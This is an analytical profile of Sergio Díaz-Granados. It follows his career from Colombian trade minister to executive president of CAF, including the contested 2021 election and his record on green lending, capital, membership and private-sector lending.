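# Sergio Díaz-Granados: from Colombian trade minister to executive president of CAF

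## Law, Colombian politics and the trade ministry, 1995–2021

Sergio Díaz-Granados Guida is a Colombian lawyer and politician who has been executive president of CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, since September 2021. He comes from Santa Marta, on Colombia's Caribbean coast, and turned 58 in October 2026. His second term runs to September 2031, according to *Sergio Díaz-Granados*, a profile by AS/COA, a New York forum on the Americas. Before joining CAF, he spent about two decades in Colombian politics and government, then six years on the board of a development bank in Washington.

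A multilateral development bank belongs to several governments, which provide its capital. Backed by that capital, the bank borrows on the capital markets and lends the money for development projects such as roads, water systems or credit for small firms. CAF started operations in 1970 and lends to companies and to its member countries, now 23. Its initials come from its old name, Corporación Andina de Fomento (Andean Development Corporation), as the Ecuadorian news site Primicias explained in *Colombia logra la presidencia de la CAF tras pulseada con Argentina*. In July 2021, CAF (2021) put its total funding since 1970 at more than $200 billion and its yearly approvals at over $14 billion. Finance ministers, central bank presidents and other senior economic officials of the shareholder countries sit on its board of directors. The board chooses the executive president for a five-year term,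 renewable once. The executive president runs the bank, approves its country and sector strategies, and can approve loans up to a ceiling that the board sets.

### From Santa Marta to the vice ministry

Díaz-Granados earned his law degree at the Universidad Externado de Colombia. He then did postgraduate studies in Spain, in public management at INAP, the national institute that trains civil servants, and in constitutional law at the University of Salamanca. *Executive Presidency*, CAF's official biography of him, adds that he also taught at Salamanca and later at Sergio Arboleda University in Colombia. Other profiles follow that text closely, often phrase for phrase, so they only weakly confirm it.

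Díaz-Granados first held elected office on the Santa Marta city council, from 1995 to 1997. Colombian municipal councils approve the budget, local taxes and land-use rules that the mayor carries out. From 1998 to 2000 he sat in the assembly of Magdalena, the department around Santa Marta, which does similar work at the departmental level alongside a governor. In 2001 he worked briefly as an adviser to Juan Manuel Santos, then finance minister. Santos later founded the party that Díaz-Granados would lead and, as president, appointed him trade minister.

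Voters in Magdalena elected Díaz-Granados to the House of Representatives for the 2002–2006 term. According to CAF, he chaired the House's economic affairs committee. Colombian bills have their first debate in a standing committee, so the chair has some influence over which bills advance and when.

He was vice minister of business development from 2006 to 2008, his first post in the executive. A vice minister prepares policy and supervises the officials who apply it, but decrees need the signatures of the minister and the president. The programme most often linked to his name from these years is Banca de las Oportunidades, a government scheme, not a bank, that aims to bring financial services to people whom ordinary banks do not reach. In his official biography, CAF says that he "worked on creating" it. CAF also credits him with reforms to the business environment and says that he headed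 the travel agencies' association, but gives no dates for that role.

### Minister of trade, industry and tourism, 2010–2013

Díaz-Granados became trade minister on 7 August 2010, the day Santos became president. The minister leads trade negotiations, but Congress has to approve a treaty and the Constitutional Court has to review it before ratification. The ministry acts more directly on other matters, such as investigating dumping, the sale of imports below their normal price. According to the slides for *Comercio exterior e inversión*, a talk Díaz-Granados gave in Cartagena in August 2012, the ministry opened 34 dumping cases between 2005 and 2012, and 15 of them ended in measures against the imports. He also chaired the boards of Bancóldex, the state-owned business bank, and of the export promotion agency now called ProColombia.

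His biographies stress the trade agreements, but the one with the United States was negotiated and signed before he became minister. Talks opened in May 2004 and closed in February 2006 after thirteen rounds, according to a chronology by the Organization of American States (OAS). An earlier minister, Jorge Humberto Botero, signed the text on 22 November 2006, as Congressional Digest records. Colombia Reports (2013), an English-language news site, mistakenly credited Díaz-Granados with signing it.

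In 2010, Colombia's free trade agreement with the United States was not yet in force. The US Congress approved it in October 2011. Colombia then had to pass the laws the agreement required, and Santos signed the implementing act on 13 April 2012. In the ministry's press release, *Se allanó el camino para entrada en vigencia del TLC con EE.UU* (2012), Díaz-Granados said everything pointed to an early start. The agreement took effect on 15 May 2012, according to *TLC Colombia-Estados Unidos* from Colombia's foreign ministry.

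Negotiators had also finished the agreement with the European Union in the spring of 2010, before he arrived, but the parties did not sign it until June 2012. His Cartagena slides from that August show the approval bill still on its way to the Colombian Congress and a European Parliament vote expected in October. The agreement began to apply provisionally in August 2013.

The Pacific Alliance, a trade bloc of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, is the initiative for which Díaz-Granados has the strongest claim to credit, though he shared the work with three other governments and with presidents who made it a personal project. The four countries launched it in April 2011 and signed its framework agreement in June 2012. According to Díaz-Granados, officials were then about to start combining the rules on goods, services, origin and customs that the members already had with one another. The protocol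 that cut most tariffs came in February 2014, after he had left the ministry.

| Partner | Position in August 2010 | Position in October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed in 2006, not in force | In force since May 2012 |
| European Union | Talks closed, not signed | Applied provisionally since August 2013 |
| Pacific Alliance | Did not exist | Framework signed, tariff protocol still to come |
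| South Korea | Talks open | Signed, not in force |
| Costa Rica, Panama, Israel | No signed agreement | Signed, not in force |
| Japan | No formal talks | Talks open |

CAF writes that he "led" the negotiations behind the Pacific Alliance and behind the entry into force of the US and European agreements. That is fair for the Pacific Alliance, but it overstates his role in the other two. He was involved in their last stage, which covered the signature of the European agreement and the legislation and start-up of both. The interest in Korea and Japan arose because Asia was, according to his slides, the most delayed part of Colombia's trade agenda and the source of its deepest deficit, with $4.1 billion of exports in 2011 against $12.8 billion of imports. Colombia had a surplus of $3.3 billion with North America.

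When Díaz-Granados resigned, the ministry's release *Renuncia ministro de comercio, industria y turismo* (2013) reported record foreign direct investment of $15.8 billion in 2012, up from $6.8 billion in 2010. He called this almost three times the level he had found, but by these figures it was 2.3 times. Investment had already exceeded the government's target in 2011, when it reached $13.3 billion. High oil and mineral prices drew much foreign money to Colombia in those years, so the rise is weak evidence of the ministry's own contribution.

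Exports outside mining and energy are a better test, because the government had made them its goal. They rose from $13 billion in 2010 to $16 billion in 2012, and he expected $19 billion for 2013. In Cartagena he had presented a plan to triple them within a decade, from a projected $15.3 billion in 2011 to $45.9 billion in 2021, which required growth of nearly 12 percent a year. The 2012 result was about 5 percent above the 2011 projection. Tourism was closer to plan, with 3.6 million foreign visitors expected in 2013 against a target of 4 million for 2014.

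### The quarrel over the US agreement

Opposition to the US agreement centred on farming. Colombian smallholders would have to compete with a much larger and richer US farm sector, and critics held that the negotiators had ignored this difference. *Efectos del TLC Colombia-EE.UU. sobre el agro*, a study of the treaty's effects on agriculture, cites earlier research on the peasant economy, which the charity Oxfam had promoted. Those researchers concluded that the talks had been based only on commercial considerations, ignoring both the asymmetry between the two economies and Washington's shared responsibility in the fight against drug trafficking.

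Senator Jorge Robledo was the treaty's most persistent opponent in Congress. Ámbito Jurídico, a Colombian legal newspaper, reported that a government minister conceded in reply to a questionnaire from Robledo that some sectors were under threat. The minister's remedy was to strictly manage the quotas Colombia had negotiated for maize, rice and milk, so that imports on favourable terms would not exceed the agreed volumes.

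Díaz-Granados mostly answered with different arguments. In *Las 100 preguntas del TLC*, a question-and-answer text from Ámbito Jurídico, he described the first container shipped under the treaty as a symbol of the increased exports to Colombia's main trading partner and investment to come, which would bring more industry and jobs. Santos had already forecast about 300,000 new jobs, according to an October 2011 government bulletin, SIG's *Gobierno pondrá en marcha Estrategia Integral para el Aprovechamiento del Libre Comercio*. Three months after the treaty took effect, Díaz-Granados cited strong export growth in building materials, clothing and dairy, as Scott (2012) reported in *FTA with US already benefits Colombia*, but he acknowledged that firms need time to adjust to a market of that size. He told the regional paper La Patria that trade treaties were like bridges that businesses had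 to cross quickly.

This argument is about exporters. Maize and rice growers who sell at home gain nothing from easier access to the US market, and the early export figures do not answer their complaint. Díaz-Granados later conceded that sales to the United States had fallen since the agreement, according to the Colombia Reports article *Colombia's trade minister admits exports to US dropped after FTA*.

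The ministry had been publicizing 299 Colombian products that had entered the US market for the first time under the treaty. In *Balance 7 años de TLC con EEUU* (2019), Robledo calculated that they made up 0.3 percent of the $96 billion that Colombia exported to the United States from 2012 to 2018. That small share undercuts the promise of new industry, which had amounted to a promise of more varied exports. It does not show whether the treaty hurt farmers, which depends on imports and rural incomes, and most of the period came after Díaz-Granados had left the ministry.

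### A seat at CAF, and the exit from government

As minister, Díaz-Granados also sat on CAF's board of directors, according to his CAF biography. The seat came with his office. As one of many directors, he had a say in the bank's general direction and in loans too large for the executive president to approve alone. CAF writes that he helped strengthen its Latin American dimension but names no decision, so it is hard to tell what he did there. He did get to know the board that would elect him in 2021.

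Accounts differ on when Díaz-Granados left the ministry because his departure took more than two weeks. He resigned on 7 October 2013 but agreed to stay until Santos found a successor. LatinNews' *In Brief* (2013) reported that Santos chose Santiago Rojas, the president of Bancóldex, on 16 October. *Decreto 2339 de 2013*, from the Presidencia de la República de Colombia, appointed Rojas with effect from 23 October, the day Díaz-Granados ceased to be minister. The earlier dates in some biographies refer to his resignation.

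Díaz-Granados said he was leaving the ministry because he had met his targets and wanted to defend the president's work from outside the government. LatinNews reported that he was leaving to become president of the Party of the U. Santos had formed the party in 2005 with many former members of the Liberal Party, according to Colombia Reports. Díaz-Granados, also a former Liberal, had earlier been secretary general of the Party of the U. A party president in Colombia has no public powers, but candidates need the party's endorsement to run under its name, and a presidential election was due in May 2014. That February he spoke for the party in support of Germán Vargas as Santos's running mate, as Alsema (2014) reported in *Liberals and U party support Vargas as Santos' running mate*. Santos won the election. The CAF and AS/COA biographies omit the party post and go straight from the ministry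 to Washington.

### The Inter-American Development Bank, 2015–2021

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) is older and larger than CAF, and its 48 members include the United States, Canada, Japan and many European countries. Its executive directors sit on the board and do not manage the bank. The IDB's *Annual Report 2016* (2017) describes a resident board of 14 directors who serve three-year terms, approve projects, set loan interest rates, authorise borrowing and pass the administrative budget. The United States and Canada each have their own director, while every other member shares one.

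The banks' own lists show that Díaz-Granados represented Colombia and Ecuador for at least his first three years as a director at the Inter-American Development Bank, and Colombia and Peru only in his last years. CAF and AS/COA both call him the director for Colombia and Peru, which CAF dates from 2015 to August 2021, while Primicias called him the director for Colombia. At the end of 2016 he represented Colombia and Ecuador, with 3.70 percent of the votes, and Peru shared a director with Chile. He still represented Colombia and Ecuador in December 2018, according to the *Annual Report 2018* of IDB Invest, the group's arm for lending to companies. By the end of 2020 Ecuador and Peru had swapped places, and the Inter-American Development Bank's annual report for that year lists him as representing Colombia and Peru, with 4.64 percent of the votes.

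A director in his position, with under 5 percent of the votes against 30 percent for the United States, gets results through persuasion and committee work. According to CAF, he chaired the policy and evaluation committee in 2016 and 2017 and the committee for IDB Invest's board in 2018 and 2019, and he became dean of the directors. He also took part in the 2015 reorganisation that combined the group's lending to companies in what became IDB Invest. During 2018, while he chaired its committee, IDB Invest's loans, equity stakes and other development assets grew from $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion, helped by $339 million in new capital from its member governments.

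The pandemic dominated the board's business in 2020. The board approved six government-backed loans for Colombia alone that year, worth close to $1.4 billion. The largest was $850 million for productive development and the creative economy. Díaz-Granados still held the post in July 2021, when CAF's board elected him executive president.

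## The 2021 election at CAF

In July 2021, Díaz-Granados won a post with wide powers over the bank's staff and agenda. Under the bank's founding treaty, the executive president legally represents the bank, hires its staff and sets their duties and pay (CAF, 2015). He also chooses the vice-presidents, but must consult the board first. He is responsible for any matter that the treaty does not assign to another body. He attends board meetings and may speak there, but he cannot vote.

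The board sets financial and credit policy, approves the annual budget, authorises bond issues and decides on the larger loans. The president proposes the budget and these loans, so he largely controls what the directors vote on. They set his pay and can dismiss him. The shareholders' meeting decides on capital increases and the distribution of profits.

### Nineteen votes

Every CAF director has one vote, unlike at the IDB, where votes are weighted by the capital each director represents. Shares matter at CAF because they determine who can name a director. Each full member country holds one "series A" share, which entitles it to a director. Some full members name a second director through their "series B" shares, which make up most of the capital. Countries that are not full members hold "series C" shares and together elect two directors. Private banks that own shares together elect one.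 Appointing or removing the president requires the votes of half plus one of all directors, including those absent, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

CAF had eleven full member countries at the time of the 2021 election. In 2005 its only full members, the Andean founders Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela, signed a protocol that opened full membership to the rest of the region (CAF, 2005). Argentina, Brazil, Panama, Paraguay, Trinidad and Tobago, and Uruguay had become full members by August 2019, according to CAF's *Corporación Andina de Fomento Debt Securities Underwriting Agreement* (2019). The next four countries joined only in 2022 and 2023, as CAF (2024) told the US securities regulator.

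Press reports of the election imply a total of 19 votes. Eleven full members, two series C directors and one director for the banks account for 14, which leaves five. Venezuela is known to have had two votes, so the five founders most probably each held a second seat. If so, the rules gave the Andean countries a much larger share of the votes than of the capital. Bolivia would have had two votes with about 6 percent of the paid-in capital (at March 2024), and Argentina one vote with nearly 12 percent. Mexico, Chile, Spain and five smaller shareholders shared two votes.

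### Why Luis Carranza left

CAF (2016) reported that its board elected Luis Carranza, twice Peru's economy and finance minister, in December 2016 for a term from April 2017 to March 2022. He resigned on 23 March 2021. In its public statement that day, CAF (2021) attributed his early exit to "political and internal issues" and mentioned neither Argentina nor harassment. The statement listed his achievements, including 28 percent growth in the bank's portfolio and a 40 percent cut in travel spending.

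Carranza's resignation letter was much blunter. The full text circulated only inside the bank, according to *La trama detrás de la renuncia del titular de la CAF*, an article in the Argentine business daily El Cronista that quotes the letter at length. Carranza wrote that in early 2020 Argentina's directors had asked him, in person and in writing, to appoint a vice-president who did not meet the requirements for the job, and that he had refused. He wanted Bernardo Requena, who had worked at CAF for more than 17 years, as vice-president for country programmes, but the board declined to back him. Carranza saw this as partly a punishment for his refusal and accused Argentina of continuing to obstruct Requena under the pretext of making the selection more transparent.

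The job was worth contesting because its holder, as the Uruguayan paper La Mañana explained, supervises CAF's offices in eleven countries and is the main link between the bank and its borrowers. Requena had been doing it on an acting basis for 15 months when Carranza asked the board for a vote of confidence in Requena. The treaty's wording required Carranza only to consult the directors, but they could dismiss him, so he had less freedom to override them in practice than on paper.

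Argentina's government said instead that Carranza was leaving because the board had received more than 100 complaints and had voted unanimously to set up a commission on abuse of authority, coercion, mistreatment and workplace harassment. If the vote was unanimous, Peru's directors also supported the inquiry, which makes it harder to dismiss as an Argentine manoeuvre.

Former employees also rejected Carranza's version. In a *Declaración pública* dated 28 March (Agrupación de exfuncionarios de CAF, 2021), 31 of them said that managers had forced them to resign through coercion and harassment, and that politics had nothing to do with it. They wrote that Carranza had reduced the matter to four pending labour suits. They wanted the board's commission to investigate because, they said, one of the managers they accused headed the bank's internal ethics committee. A commission of directors also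 mattered because the treaty gives CAF's officers immunity from court proceedings over their official acts unless the bank waives it, although employees can sue the bank itself.

Staff had made similar complaints in November 2018. Lazcano (2018), a journalist who had worked at CAF for 24 years, wrote to the chairman of the board that senior managers were pushing out experienced staff under a cost-cutting programme. She described threats to expose supposed past irregularities and said that expatriates were left with uncertain legal status when the bank withdrew their credentials. She had already written to the presidency twice without an answer. Two more letters followed within days. De Castro (2018), a senior executive in Madrid, said the bank had made him resign under threat, and Furió (2018), who worked in logistics, said she had been made to hand in a resignation letter and leave immediately.

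These grievances predate Alberto Fernández's presidency of Argentina, which began in December 2019, so his government cannot have invented them. They do not disprove Carranza's claim, since he could have run a harsh purge and also come under improper pressure a year later. He said that documents proving the pressure were with CAF's general secretariat, where any director could see them. Neither those documents nor any findings by the commission appear to have become public. The board had known of the complaints since 2018 but acted on them only when it was already quarrelling with Carranza over an appointment, which suggests that the quarrel made it take them more seriously.

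In April the board made Renny López, the bank's Venezuelan vice-president for risk, interim president, according to CAF (2021).

### Argentina's candidate and Colombia's

Argentina began sounding out other governments in mid-May on behalf of Christian Asinelli, its 45-year-old undersecretary for international financial relations. Asinelli had joined CAF's staff in 2014 and campaigned for a Paraguayan colleague, Rubén Ramírez, to become its president. When Carranza got the job instead, he apparently wanted Asinelli out. By 2020 Asinelli was back as one of Argentina's representatives on the board, alongside Gustavo Béliz, Fernández's secretary for strategic affairs.

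Argentina's government hoped that an Argentine president of CAF would steer more money into infrastructure as the region recovered from the pandemic, according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno confía en arrebatar el manejo de una caja millonaria*, which put CAF's liquid assets at $14.7 billion. Argentina already accounted for 13 percent of the bank's loans. It had also sought the presidency of the IDB the year before, with Béliz as its candidate, but the job went to Mauricio Claver-Carone, Donald Trump's nominee.

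Colombia first put forward Alberto Carrasquilla, its finance minister until May 2021, and then replaced him with Díaz-Granados. Primicias reported that President Iván Duque treated the candidacy as a personal project and had his diplomats work on it. The campaign was more national than partisan, since Duque's party had led the opposition to Santos, whose party Díaz-Granados had once headed.

*Colombian to lead regional development bank after divisions*, a Bloomberg report (Gillespie, 2021), described the race as a clash between orthodox governments, such as Brazil's and Colombia's, and populist ones in Argentina and Mexico. The table shows the reported loyalties before the vote and the number of votes each member probably had.

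| Member | Votes | Candidate it reportedly favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 2 | Díaz-Granados |
| Ecuador | 2 | Díaz-Granados |
| Peru | 2 | Díaz-Granados |
| Brazil | 1 | Díaz-Granados |
| Uruguay | 1 | Díaz-Granados |
| Panama | 1 | Díaz-Granados, in doubt to the end |
| Paraguay | 1 | Asinelli in June, then Díaz-Granados, in doubt to the end |
| Bolivia | 2 | Asinelli |
| Venezuela | 2 | Asinelli |
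| Argentina | 1 | Asinelli |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 1 | Not reported |
| Private banks | 1 | Not reported |
| Eight series C countries | 2 in all | Mexico, Spain, Portugal and the Dominican Republic for Asinelli; Chile on both lists |

The ideological reading fits the most committed governments. Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador and Uruguay had presidents of the right or centre-right, while Bolivia and Venezuela had left-wing governments that sided with Argentina. It fits the others less well. El Cronista counted Chile and Paraguay among the "progressive" governments that had promised Asinelli their votes, though conservatives governed both. By July other reports had them backing Díaz-Granados, as their ideology would suggest. Panama's president came from a social democratic party but leaned towards Díaz-Granados, while the Dominican Republic, under a business-minded president, favoured Asinelli.

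Venezuela's finances explain some of this at least as well. The country was behind on its payments to CAF for new shares, and since 2020 the bank had been buying back Venezuelan shares and using the proceeds to service the country's debt. El Cronista noted that Nicolás Maduro's government needed a friendly president at the bank because of this strain. Venezuela therefore had good reason to care who ran CAF, whatever the candidate's politics.

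### The vote in Mexico City

The board met on 5 July 2021 in the National Palace in Mexico City, with some directors taking part remotely. Asinelli and Béliz travelled there and tried until the last moment to win over Paraguay and Panama, El Cronista reported. They also tried to have Peru's vote thrown out. Peru's representative answered to the outgoing government, and the Argentines wanted a delegate loyal to Pedro Castillo, the left-wing winner of June's election, whom the electoral authorities had not yet proclaimed. So Argentina, at least, expected Peru's vote to change with the ideology of its government. The treaty offered little support for the challenge, since directors represent the shareholder and Castillo was not yet in office.

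The vote count explains the choice of targets. The Rio Times' *Colombian Sergio Díaz-Granados elected next CAF president*, based on reporting by the Argentine news site Infobae, put the threshold at 10 votes. If the five founders did have two votes each, the full members leaning towards Díaz-Granados had exactly 10 between them. If he had lost Paraguay, Panama or Peru, he would have needed support from Trinidad and Tobago, the private banks or the series C directors. Asinelli could count on five votes from full members, and both series C seats would have brought him only to seven.

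The candidates then made a deal, and The Rio Times reported a result of 17 votes to none, with Venezuela, which had two votes, abstaining. Kedzierska, in *Latin American development bank elects first ever Colombian president*, likewise wrote that every member except Venezuela had voted for Díaz-Granados. CAF (2021) gave no figures, so the exact count rests on press reports, but its statement that the board had elected him "by majority" is consistent with 17 of 19 votes and two abstentions. GlobalCapital's *Colombian candidate wins CAF presidency* said that he had obtained more votes than Asinelli, which is true of 17 to none but could suggest a closer ballot. The contest was close while the governments were canvassing, but the deal settled it before the directors voted, so the final count is a poor measure of how much support each man had that morning.

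None of these reports explains why Venezuela abstained. Duque did not recognise Maduro as Venezuela's legitimate president, so voting for Duque's candidate would have been awkward for Maduro's government, even after Argentina had given up.

In return for Argentina's support, which made the vote nearly unanimous, the Argentine official Asinelli got a vice-presidency in charge of programming, based in Buenos Aires. Díaz-Granados could offer the post because the executive president chooses the vice-presidents, and the board was to approve its terms on 8 July. It was an odd outcome, because Carranza had resigned less than four months earlier, complaining that Argentina wanted to place its own choice as vice-president. Published accounts don't identify Asinelli as the person Argentina had proposed in 2020, and after years on CAF's staff he was hardly an outsider. But his appointment came out of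 a negotiation between governments, and Carranza had argued that governments should stay out of such choices.

At the 8 July session the board also approved $645 million in loans for Argentina, which El Cronista's *Luego del traspié por la presidencia, la CAF le otorgó al país* contrasted with Argentina's defeat in the presidential vote three days earlier. The timing is weak evidence that the loans were part of the bargain, because development banks usually prepare such loans over months and Argentina had already received $958 million from CAF in 2020 under Carranza.

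According to the Argentine government, Díaz-Granados promised Argentina a broad agreement on how to strengthen CAF and said he would take Asinelli's programme into account when drawing up the bank's five-year vision. The government had reason to make this concession sound large. He also promised all shareholders that every country would have fair and inclusive participation, and after the vote he said that his commitment was "to work with all, for all without rest". Both pledges were too general for anyone to hold him to, but they addressed the complaint that a few governments had been treating the bank as their own.

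Duque called the result great news for Colombia and the region. Díaz-Granados, the first Colombian to hold the post, took office on 1 September 2021.

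## Priorities as head of CAF and re-election

In his first months at CAF, Díaz-Granados named his priorities as pandemic recovery, digital transformation and turning the bank into the region's "green bank". He also promised new members in Central America and the Caribbean and more work with private companies, according to CAF's *Informe anual 2021*. In its report on his first full year, CAF (2023) added the political aims of a stronger voice for the region in world affairs and closer regional integration.

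The table compares the main measurable results. The loan and equity figures come from CAF's audited accounts for 2021 (CAF, 2022) and 2025 (*Estados Financieros*).

| Measure | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and other operations approved in the year | $13.2 billion | $18.7 billion |
| Green share of approvals | 20% | 43% (November) |
| Loans outstanding at year end | $29.6 billion | $38.4 billion |
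| Loans to private-sector borrowers | $1.89 billion | $1.92 billion |
| Equity | $13.3 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Shareholder countries | 19 | 24 |
| Full members | 11 | 17 |
| Standard & Poor's credit rating | A+ | AA+ |

### The green bank

Díaz-Granados set his best-known target at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, two months after taking office. CAF (2021) announced that it would provide $25 billion for green operations over five years and raise their share of its financing from 24 percent in 2020 to 40 percent in 2026. The two targets are nearly equivalent, since $25 billion over five years averages $5 billion a year and 40 percent of CAF's 2021 approvals is $5.3 billion.

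The share first fell to 20 percent in 2021, when 29 percent of approvals went to the health crisis and government budget support. In October 2024, Díaz-Granados said in *CAF gearing up to transform regional development*, a GlobalMarkets interview sponsored by CAF, that he expected the share to end the year at 35 percent. CAF reported a final figure of 41 percent, so the bank met its target two years early. By the climate summit in Belém in November 2025, CAF put the share at 43 percent.

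CAF itself decides which operations are green. In a report on its 2017 lending, CAF (2018) explained that it identifies green components in projects, programmes and financial services as part of its environmental and social review. The procedure follows a 2014 tracking method from the International Development Finance Club, a group of development banks to which CAF belongs. Alicia Montalvo, CAF's head of climate action, said at a UN climate meeting that the 40 percent target covers cutting emissions, adapting to climate change, and protecting biodiversity and ecosystems. She also told the Colombian site Minuto60 that green finance carries favourable terms. Borrowers therefore have a reason to present a project as green, and CAF has a reason to agree because doing so helps it meet its target.

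The target measures approvals, and a borrower may draw the money years later or not at all. It also does not restrict the other 60 percent of lending, which could in principle include projects that raise emissions. To cover that lending, CAF (2023) made a separate commitment in July 2023 to adopt a method in 2024 for checking operations against the Paris climate agreement. It aspired to have all new operations comply from 2026.

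In November 2025 Díaz-Granados raised the target for green operations to 50 percent of approvals by 2030, and CAF pledged $40 billion for green growth over five years. The dollar pledge is easier to meet. If the 43 percent share held for all of 2025, CAF approved about $8 billion of green operations that year, and five more years at that level would reach $40 billion. Meeting the 50 percent target with total approvals at their 2025 level would take $9.3 billion a year.

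### New capital and a bigger portfolio

In December 2021 the board approved a $7 billion capital increase, the largest in CAF's history. The stated purpose was to double the loan portfolio by 2030. The board approved the increase by consensus, according to the credit-rating agency Fitch Ratings. Díaz-Granados has dated the approval to 2022, probably because the shareholders' meeting makes the final decision on capital.

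The increase consists of paid-in capital, which shareholders hand over, rather than callable capital, which they promise to provide if the bank needs it. Paid-in capital adds to equity, and lenders and rating agencies compare a bank's equity with its assets to judge how much debt it can safely carry. In Fitch Ratings' *Corporacion Andina de Fomento* (2026), equity of at least 25 percent of assets counts as "excellent". At that ratio, each new dollar of equity lets the bank borrow three more and hold four dollars of assets. CAF's ratio was 28 percent in September 2025.

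CAF keeps about a third of those assets in cash, deposits and securities rather than loans, so that it can always repay its own debts. At the end of 2025 it had $2.17 of loans for every dollar of equity. At that rate, $7 billion of new capital supports about $15 billion of loans, roughly half of what CAF needed to double its 2021 portfolio. The rest has to come mainly from retained profits.

CAF's equity grew by $4.4 billion between 2021 and 2025, and about half of that came from retained profits. Shareholders paid in about $3.5 billion under the current and earlier capital programmes, but CAF offset part of this by cancelling $1.3 billion of Venezuelan shares.

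A better credit rating lets CAF borrow at lower interest and so lend more cheaply. Standard & Poor's raised CAF's rating by three notches between 2021 and 2025. Fitch raised its rating by only one notch, to AA-, and Moody's left its rating at Aa3, though both ratings now have a positive outlook.

CAF's loans outstanding rose by 30 percent in the four years from the end of 2021, or 6.7 percent a year. Venezuela's shrinking debt held the average down, and loans to all other countries grew by 8 percent a year. At 6.7 percent a year, the portfolio would double in 2032, two years after the target date. To double it to $59 billion by the end of 2030, CAF would need growth of about 9 percent a year from 2026. The portfolio grew by 13 percent in 2025, but Fitch expects about 8 percent a year, which would leave CAF some $3 billion short.

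CAF's growth looks faster when measured by approvals, which rose by 42 percent over the same four years to a record $18.7 billion, according to Roadblock Radio's *CAF closed 2025 with historic approvals, improved risk ratings*, a repost of an account of the bank's results. That text puts the rise over 2024 at 33 percent, but it was 18 percent when measured against the $15.8 billion in CAF's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). More than half of the 2025 approvals had no sovereign guarantee, meaning no national government had promised to repay if the borrower defaulted. Such loans made up only 12 percent of the portfolio at year end, and CAF had made three-quarters of them during 2025. Many are probably short credit lines that borrowers repay and renew, so they add to approvals every year without adding much to the portfolio.

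### New members

Díaz-Granados wants CAF to have the widest geographic presence of any development bank in Latin America and the Caribbean, though he has set no numerical target. Since 2021, El Salvador, Honduras, the Bahamas, Antigua and Barbuda, and Grenada have become shareholders. El Salvador and Honduras are now full members, as are Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Barbados, which were previously minor shareholders.

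More countries are joining CAF. ESG News' *CAF Approves Record $5.2 Billion for Sustainable Development Across Latin America, Caribbean* reports that the board admitted Guatemala and Saint Lucia at a meeting in Seville. Haiti and Saint Kitts and Nevis began the process of joining in December 2025, according to CAF (2025). CAF counts six new countries under Díaz-Granados, while Fitch counts five, apparently because CAF includes Guatemala.

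New members bring capital and gain access to loans. They also make the bank safer by reducing its long-standing dependence on a few large borrowers. The six countries that became full members owed 8 percent of CAF's loans at the end of 2025, up from 4 percent in 2021. Chile and El Salvador account for most of that rise. The expansion has so far led to little lending in the smaller Caribbean states. Barbados and the Bahamas together owed $332 million, less than 1 percent of the portfolio, while Grenada and Antigua and Barbuda owed nothing.

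CAF's five largest exposures fell from 54 percent of the total at the end of 2023 to 47 percent in September 2025. Part of the drop came from a May 2025 swap in which CAF and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration each agreed to cover $700 million of the other's risk without transferring the loans themselves. CAF took on risk in Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador and Honduras and passed on risk in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Ecuador.

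### Private companies

Early in his first term, Díaz-Granados told a business forum in Panama that he was determined to make CAF the private sector's ally of choice, as reported in Decisiones Panamá's *CAF promueve la competitividad y sostenibilidad para la recuperación económica*. This priority has had the weakest results. Loans to borrowers under private control fell to $1.43 billion in 2024 and recovered in 2025 to almost exactly their 2021 level. Their share of the portfolio fell from 6.4 to 5 percent.

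CAF's own figures for private-sector lending are higher because they use a wider definition. The bank said that it disbursed more than $4.1 billion "in the private sector" in 2021, but this included money lent through public development banks, which pass it on to small firms. Those public banks owe CAF the money, although a small firm may not care whether its credit came through a public or a private bank.

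CAF's lending without a sovereign guarantee grew 52 percent in four years, to $4.7 billion. Nearly all of the increase went to public borrowers, such as state companies, development banks and local governments. Fitch expects such lending to reach 20 percent of the portfolio in the long run and notes that CAF plans to lend more to local governments and other public bodies below the national level.

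CAF has had more success in bringing in other lenders. In an A/B loan, CAF lends one part and other institutions fund the rest at their own risk. The amount those institutions had in such loans rose from $46 million at the end of 2021 to $1.18 billion at the end of 2025.

### Europe

Spain and Portugal are CAF's only European shareholders, but Europe also matters to the bank as a source of funding. In *Redefining the EU-Latin America Relationship*, an August 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, Díaz-Granados argued that the two regions would gain more from closer ties than from a piecemeal approach. The argument suits CAF, since a regional partnership needs regional institutions to carry it out.

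Díaz-Granados has no numerical target for relations between Europe and Latin America, so the evidence is mostly in particular deals. In 2025 CAF sold a €1.5 billion sustainable bond, matching its largest euro issue, and reported orders of more than €14.9 billion. Those orders show investors' confidence in CAF as a borrower more than any change in relations between the regions. CAF announced its $40 billion green pledge as European and Latin American leaders met in Santa Marta, his home town, according to Village Voice News (2025). CAF's relationship with France's development agency, AFD, goes beyond financing single projects. In a joint evaluation, AFD (2025) and CAF found the partnership relevant to both institutions' mandates, though they were judging their own work.

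### Borrowers as owners, and the Venezuelan debt

Fitch's main reservation about CAF is its ownership. Countries that borrow from the bank hold 87 percent of its subscribed capital, so the governments that set its lending policy are largely those that receive the loans. Fitch therefore rates the quality of governance as "medium" risk, though it credits CAF with a transparent structure and comprehensive internal rules. The IDB has less equity relative to its assets than CAF, but Fitch gives it the top rating, AAA, partly because it considers the IDB's business environment safer.

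Díaz-Granados sees the same ownership as a strength. In the GlobalMarkets interview he said CAF has succeeded because it is a development bank owned by developing countries, which gives members a sense of ownership and keeps the bank close to their interests. Both views can be right. Governments have a strong record of repaying CAF, and owning the bank gives them good reason to do so, but it also gives them less reason to refuse one another loans. CAF has responded on transparency by publishing more. The Salvadoran site Dinero reported that it went from four public indicators to more than thirty during 2025.

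In 2020 CAF began buying back Venezuela's shares, which covered the country's debt payments for a while. In February 2022 CAF described Venezuela as up to date with its loans "as a result of the repurchases". By the time the programme ended in July 2024, CAF had bought back $2.4 billion of shares, and Venezuela had almost none left to sell. At the end of that year CAF classed all its loans to the country as non-accrual, which means it no longer counts unpaid interest as income.

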